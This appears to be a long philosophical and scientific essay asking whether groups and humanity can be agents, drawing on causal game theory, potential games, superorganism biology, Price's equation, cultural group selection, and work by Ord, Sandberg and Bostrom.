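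They start with causal games, which are diagrams of decisions, chance events and payoffs, with arrows from causes to effects. Each item has a rule for how it depends on its causes. A decision's rule is a policy, such as "take an umbrella if the forecast is rain". The diagrams also show how the rules depend on one another. If the forecasters started guessing, a sensible woman would stop consulting them, so her rule for taking an umbrella depends on their rule for making forecasts.

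In this framework, a decision-maker is an agent with a certain utility function if its policy is a rational response to that function, whatever the other rules are. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly take "rational" to mean a best response, the policy with the highest expected utility when everything else stays fixed.

A thermostat set to keep a room warm would fail this test. It switches on a heater when the room is cold, but if someone connected it to an air conditioner instead, it would switch that on in a cold room too. Dennett is willing to grant a thermostat a few very thin beliefs. The newer test is stricter because it depends on what the thermostat would do if its actions had different effects.

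But the lectern's problem also arises in the mathematics. If a thing's utility is 5 whatever happens, every policy is equally good, so anything the thing does is a best response and everything counts as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that this description avoids false predictions only by making no predictions at all.

They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy differs between at least two sets of circumstances. This excludes the lectern and the ordinary thermostat but includes the woman, because given the same forecast of rain, she takes an umbrella when forecasters are reliable and perhaps not when they are guessing.

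This condition excludes less than it seems to. Suppose a thermostat copies the settings of the one next door, whatever effect they have. Its policy changes with circumstances, and any policy is a best response to a utility that is always 5, so the thermostat is a non-trivial agent under the definition. We should also require that the system could have acted in ways that would have shown the goal to be wrong.

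### When a simple model can replace a detailed one

Suppose a government raises the tax on petrol. We could predict the country's petrol use by modelling how each of a million drivers will respond and adding up the results, or by changing one number in a simple model of "the country". The simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if both give the same prediction for every intervention we want to consider, and also when nobody intervenes.

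A group is then a collective agent if some valid abstraction of it contains a single agent in place of the members. Whether an abstraction is valid depends on which interventions we include. A model of the country might predict the effect of any petrol tax but fail to predict what happens if half the drivers go on strike.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if its members' policies never change, whatever happens to the other rules, because the group's policy then never changes either. A hall of ordinary thermostats is therefore no more of an agent than one thermostat. The same is true of the cyanobacteria that filled the air with oxygen, if chemistry fixed each cell's response to light and water.

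The result also requires that every change in the simple model correspond to some possible change in the detailed one, and that the simple model not merge circumstances that the members can tell apart. Suppose people buy ice cream on any day above 25 degrees, but the simple model records only whether it is summer. In a hot year, the group will appear to have become keener on ice cream in summer, though nobody has changed their rule.

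Members who do respond to circumstances and all want the same thing can still fail to form an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example with the same structure as the Hi-Lo game of the café and the bus shelter. A single agent making both choices would always choose the café twice, but two separate agents might both choose the shelter.

As in Bacharach's theory, the result depends on how the two reason. If each chooses assuming that the other will then adapt, both go to the café, and a single agent is a valid abstraction of the pair.

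A group can also act on a goal that none of its members has. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with actor-critic systems, a common design in machine learning. One part, the actor, chooses actions that the other part, the critic, will score highly. The critic's only goal is to make its scores match the rewards that actions bring. Suppose one action has a 30 per cent chance of a reward and another has a 60 per cent chance. The critic learns to score them 0.3 and 0.6, and the actor picks the second. If someone swaps the chances, the critic's scores change and the actor switches to the first. Neither part has the goal of getting the reward, but the system responds just as a single agent would if that were its only goal.

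### Five countries and a thousand voters

Real groups will rarely match a single agent exactly, so it helps to measure how close they come. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution, up to a point, and suffer from the world's total pollution, but they differ in how much they care about the benefit and the harm.

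The researchers then made pollution less attractive to citizens by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network to translate these 1,000 individual changes into changes in the goals of five imaginary national agents, and predicted each country's pollution from those goals. They tested the predictions on 500 new sets of changes, against a baseline that always predicted the original pollution levels.

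| How each country decides | Error when countries are treated as agents | Error of the baseline | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG voting | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

In Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report how much they would gain or lose, and payments between them make it in their interest to report honestly. The country then picks the level that gives its citizens the highest total utility. In this simulation, such a country is exactly an agent, because adding up the citizens' utility functions gives a national function of the same form. The remaining 5 per cent of the error therefore comes from the neural network's imperfect estimates rather than from disunity among the voters.

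Median voting has no such guarantee, since it ignores how strongly people feel. Treating the countries as agents still removed most of the error.

Under the random dictator rule, each country draws one citizen by lot and follows that person's preferences. Treating countries as agents then made the predictions 9.3 per cent worse than the baseline. Much of the error was unavoidable, because nobody can predict a lottery. Such a country still seems to be an agent some of the time, because once we know who won the draw, we can use that person's goal to predict what the country will do. But the country has no single goal that lasts from one draw to the next.

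The researchers describe the simulation as a proof of concept and say they preferred simplicity to realism. The baseline is also easy to beat because it assumes that taxes and campaigns have no effect. Under VCG voting, pollution changes in direct proportion to changes in citizens' preferences, so a linear formula that doesn't mention goals could predict it perfectly.

By Dennett's standard, then, we should attribute goals to the nations only if those goals help us predict something the formula can't. They might, since an agent's goal also implies what it would do in situations the original data don't cover. If a treaty fixed one country's pollution level, we could use the other countries' goals to work out how they would respond, without running any more votes.

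### Two countries that share the damage

The utility function in the simulation also shows how strange a group's goal can be. If country c produces pollution q_c and the total is Q, the country's utility is:

A q_c − B q_c² − D Q²

The three terms are the benefit of polluting, a cost that rises with the country's own pollution, and the damage from everyone's combined pollution. Jørgensen and colleagues give a general formula for the outcome when each country does the best it can for itself. The numbers that follow are this report's own simple illustration, for two countries with A = 10 and B = D = 1.

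Country 1 will increase its pollution until the extra benefit equals the extra cost to itself, which happens when 10 − 2q₁ − 2Q = 0. The same holds for country 2. Adding the two equations gives 20 − 6Q = 0, so Q is about 3.33, and each country produces half of it.

A planner who wanted the highest joint payoff would maximize the sum of the two utilities, which is Harsanyi's formula with equal weights:

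10Q − q₁² − q₂² − 2Q²

The damage appears twice because both countries suffer it. This sum is highest when Q = 2. Both countries would be better off with the planner, so it is tempting to say that when they choose separately, they aren't acting as one agent. But their separate choices also maximize a single function:

10Q − q₁² − q₂² − Q²

This differs from the planner's goal in just one respect, which is that it counts the damage once instead of twice.

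| | Total pollution | Payoff to each country | Joint payoff | Score if damage counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate choice | 3.33 | 2.78 | 5.56 | 16.67 |
| Planner | 2 | 5 | 10 | 14 |

So the pair acts like a single agent that overlooks half the harm it does to itself. Neither country has that agent's goal, because each cares about its own benefit and damage and is indifferent to how much the other gains from polluting.

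Imagining a single agent also lets us predict how the countries would respond to a tax. If a tax lowers A to 7 in country 1, that country cuts its pollution to 0.67 and the other raises its own to 2.17. An agent maximizing the single function would choose the same levels, given the same change to country 1's benefit. The imaginary agent would pass the test for any tax of this kind.

A goal that perfectly predicts what countries do separately can be quite wrong about what they will agree to in a binding treaty. Suppose someone offers the two countries a treaty that limits each to a pollution level of 1. The imaginary agent would refuse, since its score would fall from 16.67 to 14. The actual governments would both sign, because each would gain 5 − 2.78 = 2.22.

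### Potential games

The economists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley studied this kind of situation in a 1996 paper on what they called potential games. In the simplest version, a game has a potential if a single function changes by exactly as much as any player's payoff whenever that player alone changes her action. A player who acts to raise her own payoff then also raises the function's value.

Suppose our two countries start at the planner's levels of 1 each, and country 1 doubles its pollution. Its payoff rises from 5 to 7. The potential, which counts damage once, also rises by 2, from 14 to 16. The other country's payoff falls from 5 to 0, but that loss doesn't affect the potential.

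Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, splits a game into several smaller games played at the same time. In each smaller game, only some players' choices matter. The original game has a potential exactly when the players whose choices matter in each smaller game all have the same payoffs in it. The potential is the sum of these shared payoffs.

In the pollution game, Q² expands to q₁² + q₂² + 2q₁q₂, and the last term is the damage that arises only because both countries pollute. Both countries lose the same 2q₁q₂, so it enters the potential once. The harm country 2 suffers from q₁² doesn't enter, because country 2 can't change it.

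Many games have no potential. For example, suppose a smuggler can land at either of two harbours and a customs officer can watch only one. If they are at the same harbour, the smuggler wants to move. When he does, the officer wants to follow, then the smuggler wants to move back, and the officer wants to follow again. After these four moves they are where they began, and every move has made the mover better off. A potential would have to rise four times and end up where it started, so there can't be one. We can predict the smuggler and the officer well from their separate goals, but no shared goal explains their moves.

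Economists had asked a similar question about industries. A monopolist maximizes profit, and a perfectly competitive market behaves as if one agent were maximizing social welfare, although everyone in it is selfish. In *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, Slade (1994) works out the conditions under which a few rival firms also act as if one agent were maximizing an objective, which she calls "fictitious". She also shows that if the firms settle at a point that doesn't maximize this objective, that point will generally be unstable.

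The objective can be so odd that it's hard to imagine why anyone would want it. Suppose two firms have no costs, and the price is 12 minus the number of units they sell between them. A monopolist would sell 6 units, but the two rivals sell 4 each, which happens to maximize their joint profit plus the product of their outputs.

Dennett's view seems to commit him to saying that the pair of firms wants it anyway, provided the prediction is reliable and useful enough. A more cautious conclusion is that we can sometimes predict a group's behaviour by modelling it mathematically as one agent, even when nobody could identify such an agent in the world. The two firms have no shared record of how the industry is doing, and nobody in either firm could notice that the pair was missing its goal and respond, as a company's accountants can.

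### Which predictions about humanity would pass?

Anyone who wants to show by this test that humanity is an agent has to name a goal and then predict from it how people's collective behaviour would change in new circumstances. The prediction should also do better than one based on smaller agents.

Ngo's drive to survive and thrive predicts behaviour poorly wherever people share the damage from what they do. In the pollution game with ten identical countries instead of two, a planner would allow total pollution of about 0.5, but countries choosing separately produce about 4.5. Each country then gets a payoff of about −16, compared with 0 if nobody had polluted. An agent that cared about its members' survival and comfort would not choose this outcome.

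We can still call the ten countries an agent if we attribute to them the goal that counts damage once. But the more players there are, the further this goal gets from anything they would endorse. If eight billion people each chose for themselves in such a game, humanity would act like an agent that weighed the harm to everyone as if only one person suffered it. Real carbon emissions are more complicated, partly because governments make some of the choices.

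The goal that fits also depends on how the harm is distributed. If pollution harms one of two countries half as much as the other, the imaginary agent gives double weight to what the less vulnerable country gains from its own pollution. The weights differ because those who suffer less have less reason to hold back. Nobody would choose these weights as a fair way to combine people's interests.

Narrower goals predict humanity's behaviour better. Suppose humanity wants palm oil, which comes from plantations that often replace tropical forest. We would then expect other companies to plant more if one stopped clearing land, and clearing to slow if someone invented a cheap substitute. Both predictions seem likely to be correct. Palm oil also remains available when particular suppliers fail, much as the stockbroker's order goes through whichever finger he dials with.

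Still, we could make the same predictions from supply and demand, assuming only that separate buyers want cheap oil and growers want to make money. We could also predict more that way, such as who will pay if the harvest is poor. And the desire for palm oil that we attribute to humanity has about as little content as a thermostat's beliefs. Dennett points out that the same device could regulate the water in a tank as easily as the heat in a room, so very little ties its states to one meaning. A system has richer beliefs and goals when it has many ways of learning about the world and acting on it, all of which have to fit together. If we try to give the palm-oil agent richer goals by including what humanity does about forests, gorillas and the climate, the predictions start to conflict.

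Dennett accepts that two interpretations of a person may sometimes fit about equally well, with no further fact about which is right. He thinks this hardly matters in practice for human beings, because any workable interpretation has to account for so much behaviour. It matters a great deal for humanity, because one observer could say that humanity wants to keep its forests but is weak-willed, and another that it wants to clear them but feels guilty. Neither could predict which forests will be standing in ten years, while someone who knew the owners and the local police might have a good idea.

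War is even harder to predict from a single goal, because attackers and defenders are often like a smuggler and a customs officer, with one side trying to avoid the other and the other trying to catch it. There may then be no potential function for even an imaginary agent to maximize.

The predictions most likely to pass concern things that almost everybody wants. If astronomers found a large asteroid that would hit the Earth in twenty years, an observer could reasonably bet that humanity would try to deflect it. The observer could predict this by treating humanity as a single agent that wants to live. But any government with big enough rockets would have reason to deflect the asteroid just to save its own citizens, so someone who never considered humanity as a whole would make the same bet.

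## Superorganisms: groups whose members no longer compete

A single goal can predict what a group will do and still belong only to its members, as the wish to survive an asteroid does. Biologists can ask instead what natural selection has shaped. A heart looks designed to pump blood because animals with better hearts left more descendants. Gardner's encyclopedia entry *Group Selection* (2017) defines group adaptation as the same appearance of design at the level of a group. A group with such adaptations has something like a purpose of its own.

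*Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms* quotes the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler, who compared an ant colony with an animal's body. He likened the queen to the egg and the castes of workers to different tissues, and could find no purpose in the colony beyond surviving until it could produce more colonies. Biologists call such a colony a superorganism. But unlike the cells of a body, which are nearly always genetically identical, the ants in a nest usually differ genetically, so an ant can sometimes spread her own genes in place of her nestmates'.

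### Selection between groups and within them

George Price, an American who taught himself population genetics in London, found an equation around 1970 that separates these two effects. If p is how common a gene is, its expected change over one generation is:

Δp = cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) + average of cov(wᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ)

Here wᵢ is the average number of offspring in group i, divided by the average for the whole population, and pᵢ is the gene's frequency in that group. The symbols with two subscripts are the same quantities for individual j in group i. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The first term measures selection between groups, and the second measures selection within them.

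Suppose twenty birds live in two flocks of ten. Some carry a gene that makes them call when they see a hawk, and they pass it on to their offspring. The call protects the flock but draws the hawk's attention to the caller.

| | Flock A | Flock B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callers at the start | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Offspring per caller | 4 | 1 | – |
| Offspring per silent bird | 5 | 2 | – |
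| Callers among the offspring | 32 of 42 (76%) | 2 of 18 (11%) | 34 of 60 (57%) |

Callers become rarer in both flocks but more common overall, because the flock with more callers has more than twice as many young. The average bird has 3 offspring. Flock A averages 4.2, so its relative success is 1.4, and flock B's is 0.6. The two terms are:

- Between flocks: ½ × [(1.4 − 1)(0.8 − 0.5) + (0.6 − 1)(0.2 − 0.5)] = 0.12
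- Within flocks: 0.8 × 0.2 × (4/3 − 5/3) ≈ −0.053, which is the same in both

They add up to 0.067, the rise from 50 to 57 per cent.

The second term would be zero if every bird in a flock had the same expected number of young, and callers would then reach 62 per cent. It would also be zero if each flock consisted of clones, because no flock would contain both callers and silent birds.

### When a group is adapted as a whole

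The gene for calling spreads by helping the flock, but this doesn't make the flock a unit with a purpose. Gardner and Grafen, in *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), describe a group as an agent trying to have as many offspring as possible, and ask when this description matches what selection does. They check six links between the description and selection. For example, if every group is already doing as well as it can, no gene should become more common, and if all groups do equally badly, at least one new variant should be able to spread.

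All six links hold for groups of clones. Four hold if competition within groups is fully repressed, so that all members can expect equal reproductive success. None is guaranteed if members differ genetically and can compete.

The two links that fail under repressed competition depend on new variants coming together in the right groups. Suppose a flock would do best with one lookout and nine foragers, each kind with its own gene. A new lookout gene might appear in a flock without suitable foragers and bring no benefit, so the population could remain stuck with a worse arrangement. This mismatch can't arise in a group of clones, because one genotype determines the traits of the whole group. Twyman and Gardner (2026), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, suggest that the two links might hold if whole groups with the right mix could arrive from elsewhere.

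The biologist David Sloan Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober set a lower standard. They count a trait as a group adaptation if it evolved through selection between groups, even while selection within groups works against it. The birds' alarm call meets that standard. Gardner and Grafen reply that this confuses what selection acts on with what the resulting trait is for.

The stricter standard seems better for deciding whether a group is an agent. The philosopher Samir Okasha argues in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) that we can treat an organism as an agent only if it has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved to serve one overall goal. A bird's wings, eyes and kidneys all help it reproduce. In a flock of callers and silent birds, some traits evolved because they help the flock and others because they help a bird do better than its neighbours.

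No animal has perfect unity of purpose either. Some mice carry a stretch of DNA that disables sperm lacking it. A male with one copy passes it to about nine-tenths of his young instead of half, although males with two copies are often sterile. We still treat mice as agents because most of their genes spread only by helping the mouse. Gardner and Grafen likewise accept that no real group will have completely eliminated selection within it, and recommend treating a group as adapted where that selection is negligible.

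### Cooperation and conflict on separate scales

David Queller and Joan Strassmann start from how the parts of a group behave towards each other. In *Beyond society* (2009), they define an organism by near-unanimous cooperation among its parts, with almost no conflict. Since a group can have a lot of both or very little of either, they use two scales:

| | Little conflict | Much conflict |
|---|---|---|
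| **Much cooperation** | organisms, such as a mouse or a honeybee colony | societies, such as a pack of wolves |
| **Little cooperation** | simple groups, such as the people on a beach | competitors, such as gulls fighting over a chip |

The definition doesn't require the parts to be related, to touch each other or to belong to the same species, so some partnerships between species count as organisms. *The social organism* adds that an organism must not belong to anything larger that is equally unified. Liver cells cooperate closely, but the liver is not an organism because it belongs to an animal that is at least as unified.

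Humanity would go near the top right, where cooperation and conflict are both high. Most people eat food that strangers grew, and many of their taxes pay for weapons to use against other strangers. A person's body is far more unified than any group that person belongs to. *Contextual organismality* objects that placing a group at one point on such a graph treats its balance of cooperation and conflict as fixed, when that balance can change with the group's surroundings.

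### Inside a honeybee colony

A honeybee colony in summer has one queen, tens of thousands of female workers, and some males. Workers can't mate, but they have ovaries, and unfertilized bee eggs develop into males. So a worker can have sons, and whether she gains by it depends on how closely she is related to the males the colony could raise instead.

She shares half her genes by descent with her own son and a quarter with the queen's son, who is her brother. For another worker's son, the average depends on the number of males, n, that the queen mated with:

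1/8 + 1/(4n)

If the queen mates with one male, a worker's relatedness to her nephews (other workers' sons) is 3/8, which is higher than her relatedness to her brothers (the queen's sons). If the queen mates with two males, the two are equal. Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more, which lowers a worker's relatedness to her nephews to 0.15 or less. A honeybee worker therefore passes on more of her genes through a son of her own than through a son of the queen, and more through a son of the queen than through another worker's son. Selection can favour both laying eggs and destroying the eggs that other workers lay.

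Honeybee workers can lay eggs, but they also remove eggs laid by other workers, a behaviour called worker policing. In 1989, Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher put eggs from workers and queens into honeybee colonies and found that workers removed nearly all the worker-laid eggs within a day but left many of the queen-laid ones. Workers in the western honeybee lay about 7 per cent of the male eggs, but only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. In the eastern honeybee, less than 1 per cent of male brood comes from workers, according to *Drones Do Not Drift between Nests in a Wild Population*. If a colony loses its queen and can't raise another, policing breaks down and many workers begin to lay.

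Relatedness is only part of the explanation. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* argues that biologists have neglected another part, the efficiency colonies lose when workers spend their time reproducing. Other bees also show how much policing matters. In one Mexican bumblebee, workers produce about 85 per cent of the males, according to genetic tests in *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae*.

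Gardner and Grafen think policing evolves because each worker gains by it, not as an adaptation of the colony comparable to an immune system. A colony can't have adaptations of its own until something has stopped its members from competing, so policing has to come first.

Policing also doesn't end every conflict. *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms* (Strassmann and Queller, 2007) describes conflicts over which female becomes queen and how many males to raise. If the queen has mated only once, her workers are three times as closely related to their sisters as to their brothers, while she is equally related to both. So even completely sterile workers can benefit from raising more females than the queen would.

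Twyman and Gardner prove that all six links hold for a colony with one queen and sterile workers. This is true even if the workers' genes determine what the colony does, although selection can act on those genes only if the workers are related to the queen. If workers lay eggs or there are several queens, all six links fail. Colonies in which one queen lays all the eggs are rare, and Twyman and Gardner know of them only in some stingless bees and some ants. The honeybee fails the exact test, but narrowly enough that Gardner and Grafen treat most of its colony-level traits as adaptations of the colony.

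Unity of purpose gives a group a goal but not beliefs. An oak is unified but probably represents very little. Honeybee colonies represent more, as Thomas Seeley's experiments on swarms looking for a new home show. Scouts inspect holes in trees and dance longer for good ones, which sends more scouts there. When enough scouts have gathered at one site, the swarm prepares to move in. Seeley offered swarms four mediocre boxes and one good one, and they chose the good one in four of five trials. Few scouts visit more than one site, so the comparison is made mostly by the swarm as a whole. This makes a colony a strong candidate for group agency as well as for being an organism.

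### Are human societies becoming superorganisms?

Biologists call it a major transition when units that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger one, as single cells did when animals evolved. Andrew Bourke's review, *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (2023), concludes that insect colonies had to deal with conflict from the start, whereas the first clumps of cells were clones, so conflict arose only in their descendants.

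The philosopher Herbert Spencer compared society to an organism in the nineteenth century. *Human societal development* traces the modern version of this idea, that people are themselves going through such a transition, to the mid-1990s. In 2007 the biologist Stephen Stearns asked whether humans had stalled partway through it. *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution* attributes the decisive change to grain farming, which it compares with the fungus farming of some ants and termites.

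Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, make the most ambitious recent case. Their argument, published in the journal *BioScience* in 2025, runs roughly as follows:

1. Culture solves problems of survival much faster than genetic evolution does.
2. Groups maintain much of this culture, for example through hospitals and schools.
3. So how long people live and how many children they have depends increasingly on their group's culture and less on their own genes.
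4. People therefore evolve to depend more on their groups, which may eventually become superorganisms that adapt through cultural change.

The first two steps are plausible. A woman who would once have died in childbirth can now have a caesarean, and whether she gets one depends more on where she lives than on her genes. According to Nautilus' *Has culture overtaken genes in human evolution*, Waring and Wood also propose a way to measure how quickly culture is replacing genes in shaping people's traits and reproductive success.

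That measurement would test the third step better than the fourth, because people can depend completely on a group without sharing its purpose. A city dweller would soon go hungry if the supermarkets closed, but she doesn't have to care about their profits, and she may be planning to open a rival shop.

### Cultural and genetic differences between groups

Selection between groups can act only on differences between them. Geneticists measure these differences with F_ST, the share of total variation that lies between groups. For the two flocks, the variance between them is 0.09 and the total variance is 0.25, so F_ST is 0.36.

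Let G be how many more young the average bird has in a flock of callers than in a silent flock, and c how many fewer a caller has than a silent bird beside it. If these effects are steady, Price's equation implies that calling spreads when:

G/c > (1 − F_ST) / F_ST

In the example, G is 4 and c is 1. The right-hand side is 0.64/0.36, or about 1.8, so calling spreads.

Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope*, compared genetic and cultural differences between neighbouring populations, using answers to the World Values Survey to measure culture. The average F_ST was roughly 0.005 for genes and 0.08 for culture.

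| | F_ST | Group benefit needed, as a multiple of the individual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.005 | 199 |
| Culture | 0.08 | 11.5 |

A gene for self-sacrifice could spread this way only if it benefited the group enormously. A custom of self-sacrifice needs to bring a much smaller benefit, though 11.5 is still a lot. A custom's "offspring" are the people who adopt it, so it can spread when outsiders copy it as well as when its followers have children.

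Migration explains much of the difference. When a defeated people joins the victors, the two groups' genes mix, but the defeated people's children may grow up with the victors' language and rules. Bownds (2009), in *Prosociality in large human groups more*, quotes the conclusion that selection on culture can be strong where selection on genes between groups is weakest.

Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, looked for signs of such selection among 759 members of four herding peoples in Kenya. Participants were more willing to cooperate with members of other groups whose culture was more like their own, as we would expect if competition between cultural groups had shaped the norms of cooperation. But people may simply trust those whose manners they understand, and long contact could make two groups both friendlier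 to each other and more alike.

The result also depends on which groups we compare. Ethnic groups within the same country differ much less, with only about 1 or 2 per cent of the variation in World Values Survey answers lying between them. At 1.5 per cent, a custom would need to benefit the group about 66 times as much as it harms the individual.

### Competition inside human societies

Even an F_ST of 0.08 leaves 92 per cent of cultural variation within groups. Selection between societies may well have made people more cooperative, but it hasn't stopped selection within societies. In Gardner and Grafen's scheme, human societies are among the groups for which none of the six links is guaranteed.

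Every society leaves most of its members able to have children, and some members have many more than others. The biologist Richard Alexander suggested that rules against having several wives work a little like policing, because they stop powerful men from fathering most of the next generation. These rules reduce the differences in how many children people have but don't eliminate them. China's one-child policy, which lasted from about 1980 to 2015, restricted childbearing more than most governments' policies have, but it mainly limited how many children couples had rather than reserving parenthood for a few, and many families evaded it.

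People can also move from one society to another. Around 300 million live outside the country where they were born, and most of them can work, marry and raise children in their new country. A honeybee worker can't start a colony of her own, and an ant that wanders into a foreign nest is likely to die there.

Waring and Wood could reply that genetic reproduction matters less once people inherit most of what they need through culture. But cultural competition within societies is intense too. Churches compete for the same believers and parties for the same voters, and a slogan can spread because it is catchy even if it harms the country. A society might suppress this competition by banning rival parties and faiths, but it would lose a source of new ideas that might help it against other societies.

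Some smaller human groups come closer to a colony. The Cistercians, an order of monks, began with one abbey in Burgundy in 1098 and had more than 500 by about 1200. Monks had no legitimate children and owned nothing individually. Abbeys founded daughter abbeys that followed the same rule, and the abbot of the mother house was supposed to visit every year to check that they did. The order therefore had a population of groups, a way for groups to reproduce, and a form of policing. But it had to recruit all its monks from outside families, so it could not replace those families.

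### Only one humanity

Even if the argument holds for societies, it can't simply be extended to the species, because there is only one humanity. With a single group, wᵢ in Price's equation is always 1, because the group's average is the population's average. The first term is therefore zero, and all selection takes place within the group.

Richard Dawkins made a similar objection to the Gaia hypothesis in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). James Lovelock had proposed that living things regulate the Earth's atmosphere and keep the planet habitable. Dawkins argued that natural selection could have produced such regulation only if there had been many rival planets, with the badly regulated ones dying and the others reproducing. Without them, a plant that used resources to make oxygen for everyone's benefit would leave fewer offspring than plants that didn't.

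Someone might reply that other species are humanity's rivals. We can treat species as the groups in Price's equation, and selection among them seems to happen. In the nightshade family, plants often evolve the ability to fertilize themselves, which can help an individual plant when no partner is near. But lineages that do so seem to die out more often, which helps explain why many nightshades still need a partner.

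This reply doesn't show that humanity is a superorganism. A species reproduces by splitting into new species, and ours hasn't done so. Several human species, including the Neanderthals, shared the planet until about 40,000 years ago, and perhaps ours outlasted the others because its members cooperated better. But that would be one round of selection among a few species, some of which interbred, and it would not have stopped the survivors from competing with one another.

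Competition with other animals doesn't suppress that internal competition either. When hunters drive wolves away from a herd of deer, their own camp gets the venison. People in the next valley get nothing, and the wolves may move into their territory.

Another reply is that a single system can become well adapted just by lasting. The biologist Ford Doolittle, once a critic of Gaia, has argued that survival without reproduction can count as a kind of selection. Humanity might similarly pass through unstable arrangements until it reached a stable one. We could then expect that arrangement to last, but durability is weak evidence of purpose because things without a purpose, such as granite boulders, are also durable.

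If people settled several planets and rarely travelled between them, selection could act on a population of humanities. But it would be very slow, and the people within each humanity would still compete with their neighbours. Designing a group gives it a purpose much faster. For example, the members of a housing co-operative can do this in an evening if they agree on the rules.

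## How far humanity acts as one today

States have tried to give the world a common purpose through treaties and organizations that nearly all of them have joined. The best case for treating humanity as an agent rests on what these have achieved. Scientists noticed that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed to stop making them, and fridges changed on every continent. This looks like an agent recognizing a danger, wanting to avoid it and acting. The process took decades and some of those involved cheated, but no real agent is perfectly coherent.

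### Ord's two statements about humanity

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord treats humanity as a group agent "comprising all of us over all time" in a passage from *The Precipice* (2020), quoted in Sandberg's *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks* (2025). Ord asks which of humanity's dispositions help it to flourish and which get in the way, and calls them civilizational virtues and vices. For example, a humanity that prepared for pandemics would be prudent, and one that mistreats animals may lack compassion.

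Yet Ord also writes, in *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, that "humanity is not a coherent agent", because people disagree deeply about what to do and constantly compete. He adds that this is true of all collective agents, but that we still talk about a company's interests or a country's priorities.

The two statements are compatible because an agent can be incoherent, as most people are to some extent. Ord also leaves open whether civilizational virtues matter in themselves or are just useful for diagnosing weaknesses. The second option doesn't require humanity to be an agent. We can ask what people could achieve by acting together even if they never do, much as a doctor can ask what would make a town healthier without assuming the town makes decisions.

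If Ord means the first statement literally, the comparison with a company is weaker than he suggests, because humanity has no board to settle its disagreements. His group agent also includes about a hundred billion dead people and everyone not yet born, none of whom can take part in a decision now.

The diagnosis can also mislead. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent who is growing stronger but is still impulsive. He assumes that a typical species lasts a million years and that ours is 200,000 years old, like a 16-year-old who will live to 80. A teenager who drives too fast mainly needs more self-control. But in the pollution game, every country can think carefully about the future and still pollute too much, because others suffer part of the damage. More patience would do little to help such countries, which need an agreement that each has a reason to keep.

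### Sandberg's argument that humanity can have virtues

Anders Sandberg, of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, tries to show that talk of civilizational virtue can be literally true. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A group can have virtues that don't consist in its members' having them.
2. Humanity has a character, in the sense of lasting dispositions that could have been different.
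3. No law of history fixes what humanity does, so it has something like free will.
4. Its institutions allow it to reflect on its behaviour and sometimes change it, which amounts to collective agency.
5. So humanity can in principle have virtues, and it may become more autonomous as people coordinate better.

The first step is plausible. Individual scientists can be biased and stubborn, but science as a whole corrects many mistakes because researchers check each other's work. But Sandberg recognizes that good results are not enough to make a group virtuous. A market may make a country prosperous without any trader aiming at that. The market is virtuous if group virtue requires only stable good behaviour, but not on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's account, which requires members to commit themselves to a good end.

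Sandberg supports the second step by comparing past civilizations. Viking settlers seized opportunities as they found them, Greek cities planned their colonies, and the Chinese empire expanded mainly by absorbing its neighbours. If civilizations can differ this much, the global one presumably has a character too. But a group can have a character without being an agent. One beach crowd may be rowdier than another every summer, for example, though neither has a goal.

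In the third step, Sandberg addresses an old worry, which he traces to the Victorian writer Winwood Reade, that individuals are free but the species obeys mathematical laws. In the same way, gas molecules move in complicated ways, but their average behaviour produces a predictable pressure. Sandberg replies, following Karl Popper, that new ideas change history and nobody can predict an idea before someone has it. He cites the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, where a particular set of people, with a fair amount of luck, created the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

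This is a good reply to Reade, but something can be unpredictable without making choices. Sandberg himself compares history to an earthquake, which can start when one grain of rock slips.

So the case depends mostly on institutions. Sandberg describes how people became greener: scientists noticed dangers, activists publicized them, and governments and international organizations responded with laws and treaties. This looks like reflection followed by action. But particular parliaments and organizations made the decisions he describes, and we need a further reason to attribute them to humanity.

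Gilbert's joint commitment, which Sandberg discusses, could supply it. Sandberg argues that people may not need an explicit agreement to form a plural subject, since humanity couldn't otherwise be one. But if joint commitment requires people to express their readiness to commit, and humanity doesn't meet that requirement, we should conclude that humanity is not a plural subject rather than relax the requirement.

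Sandberg concludes that humanity has little autonomy today because no authority stands above the states. He thinks it still has far more than it did a few centuries ago.

### The two powers of a singleton

A world with such an authority might be what Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency would have two powers in particular:

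- It could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy.
- It could effectively control major features of its domain, including taxes and who gets which territory.

A world democracy, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine could be a singleton. Bostrom uses "agency" broadly enough to include a shared moral code, if following it led the whole world to coordinate its behaviour towards goals.

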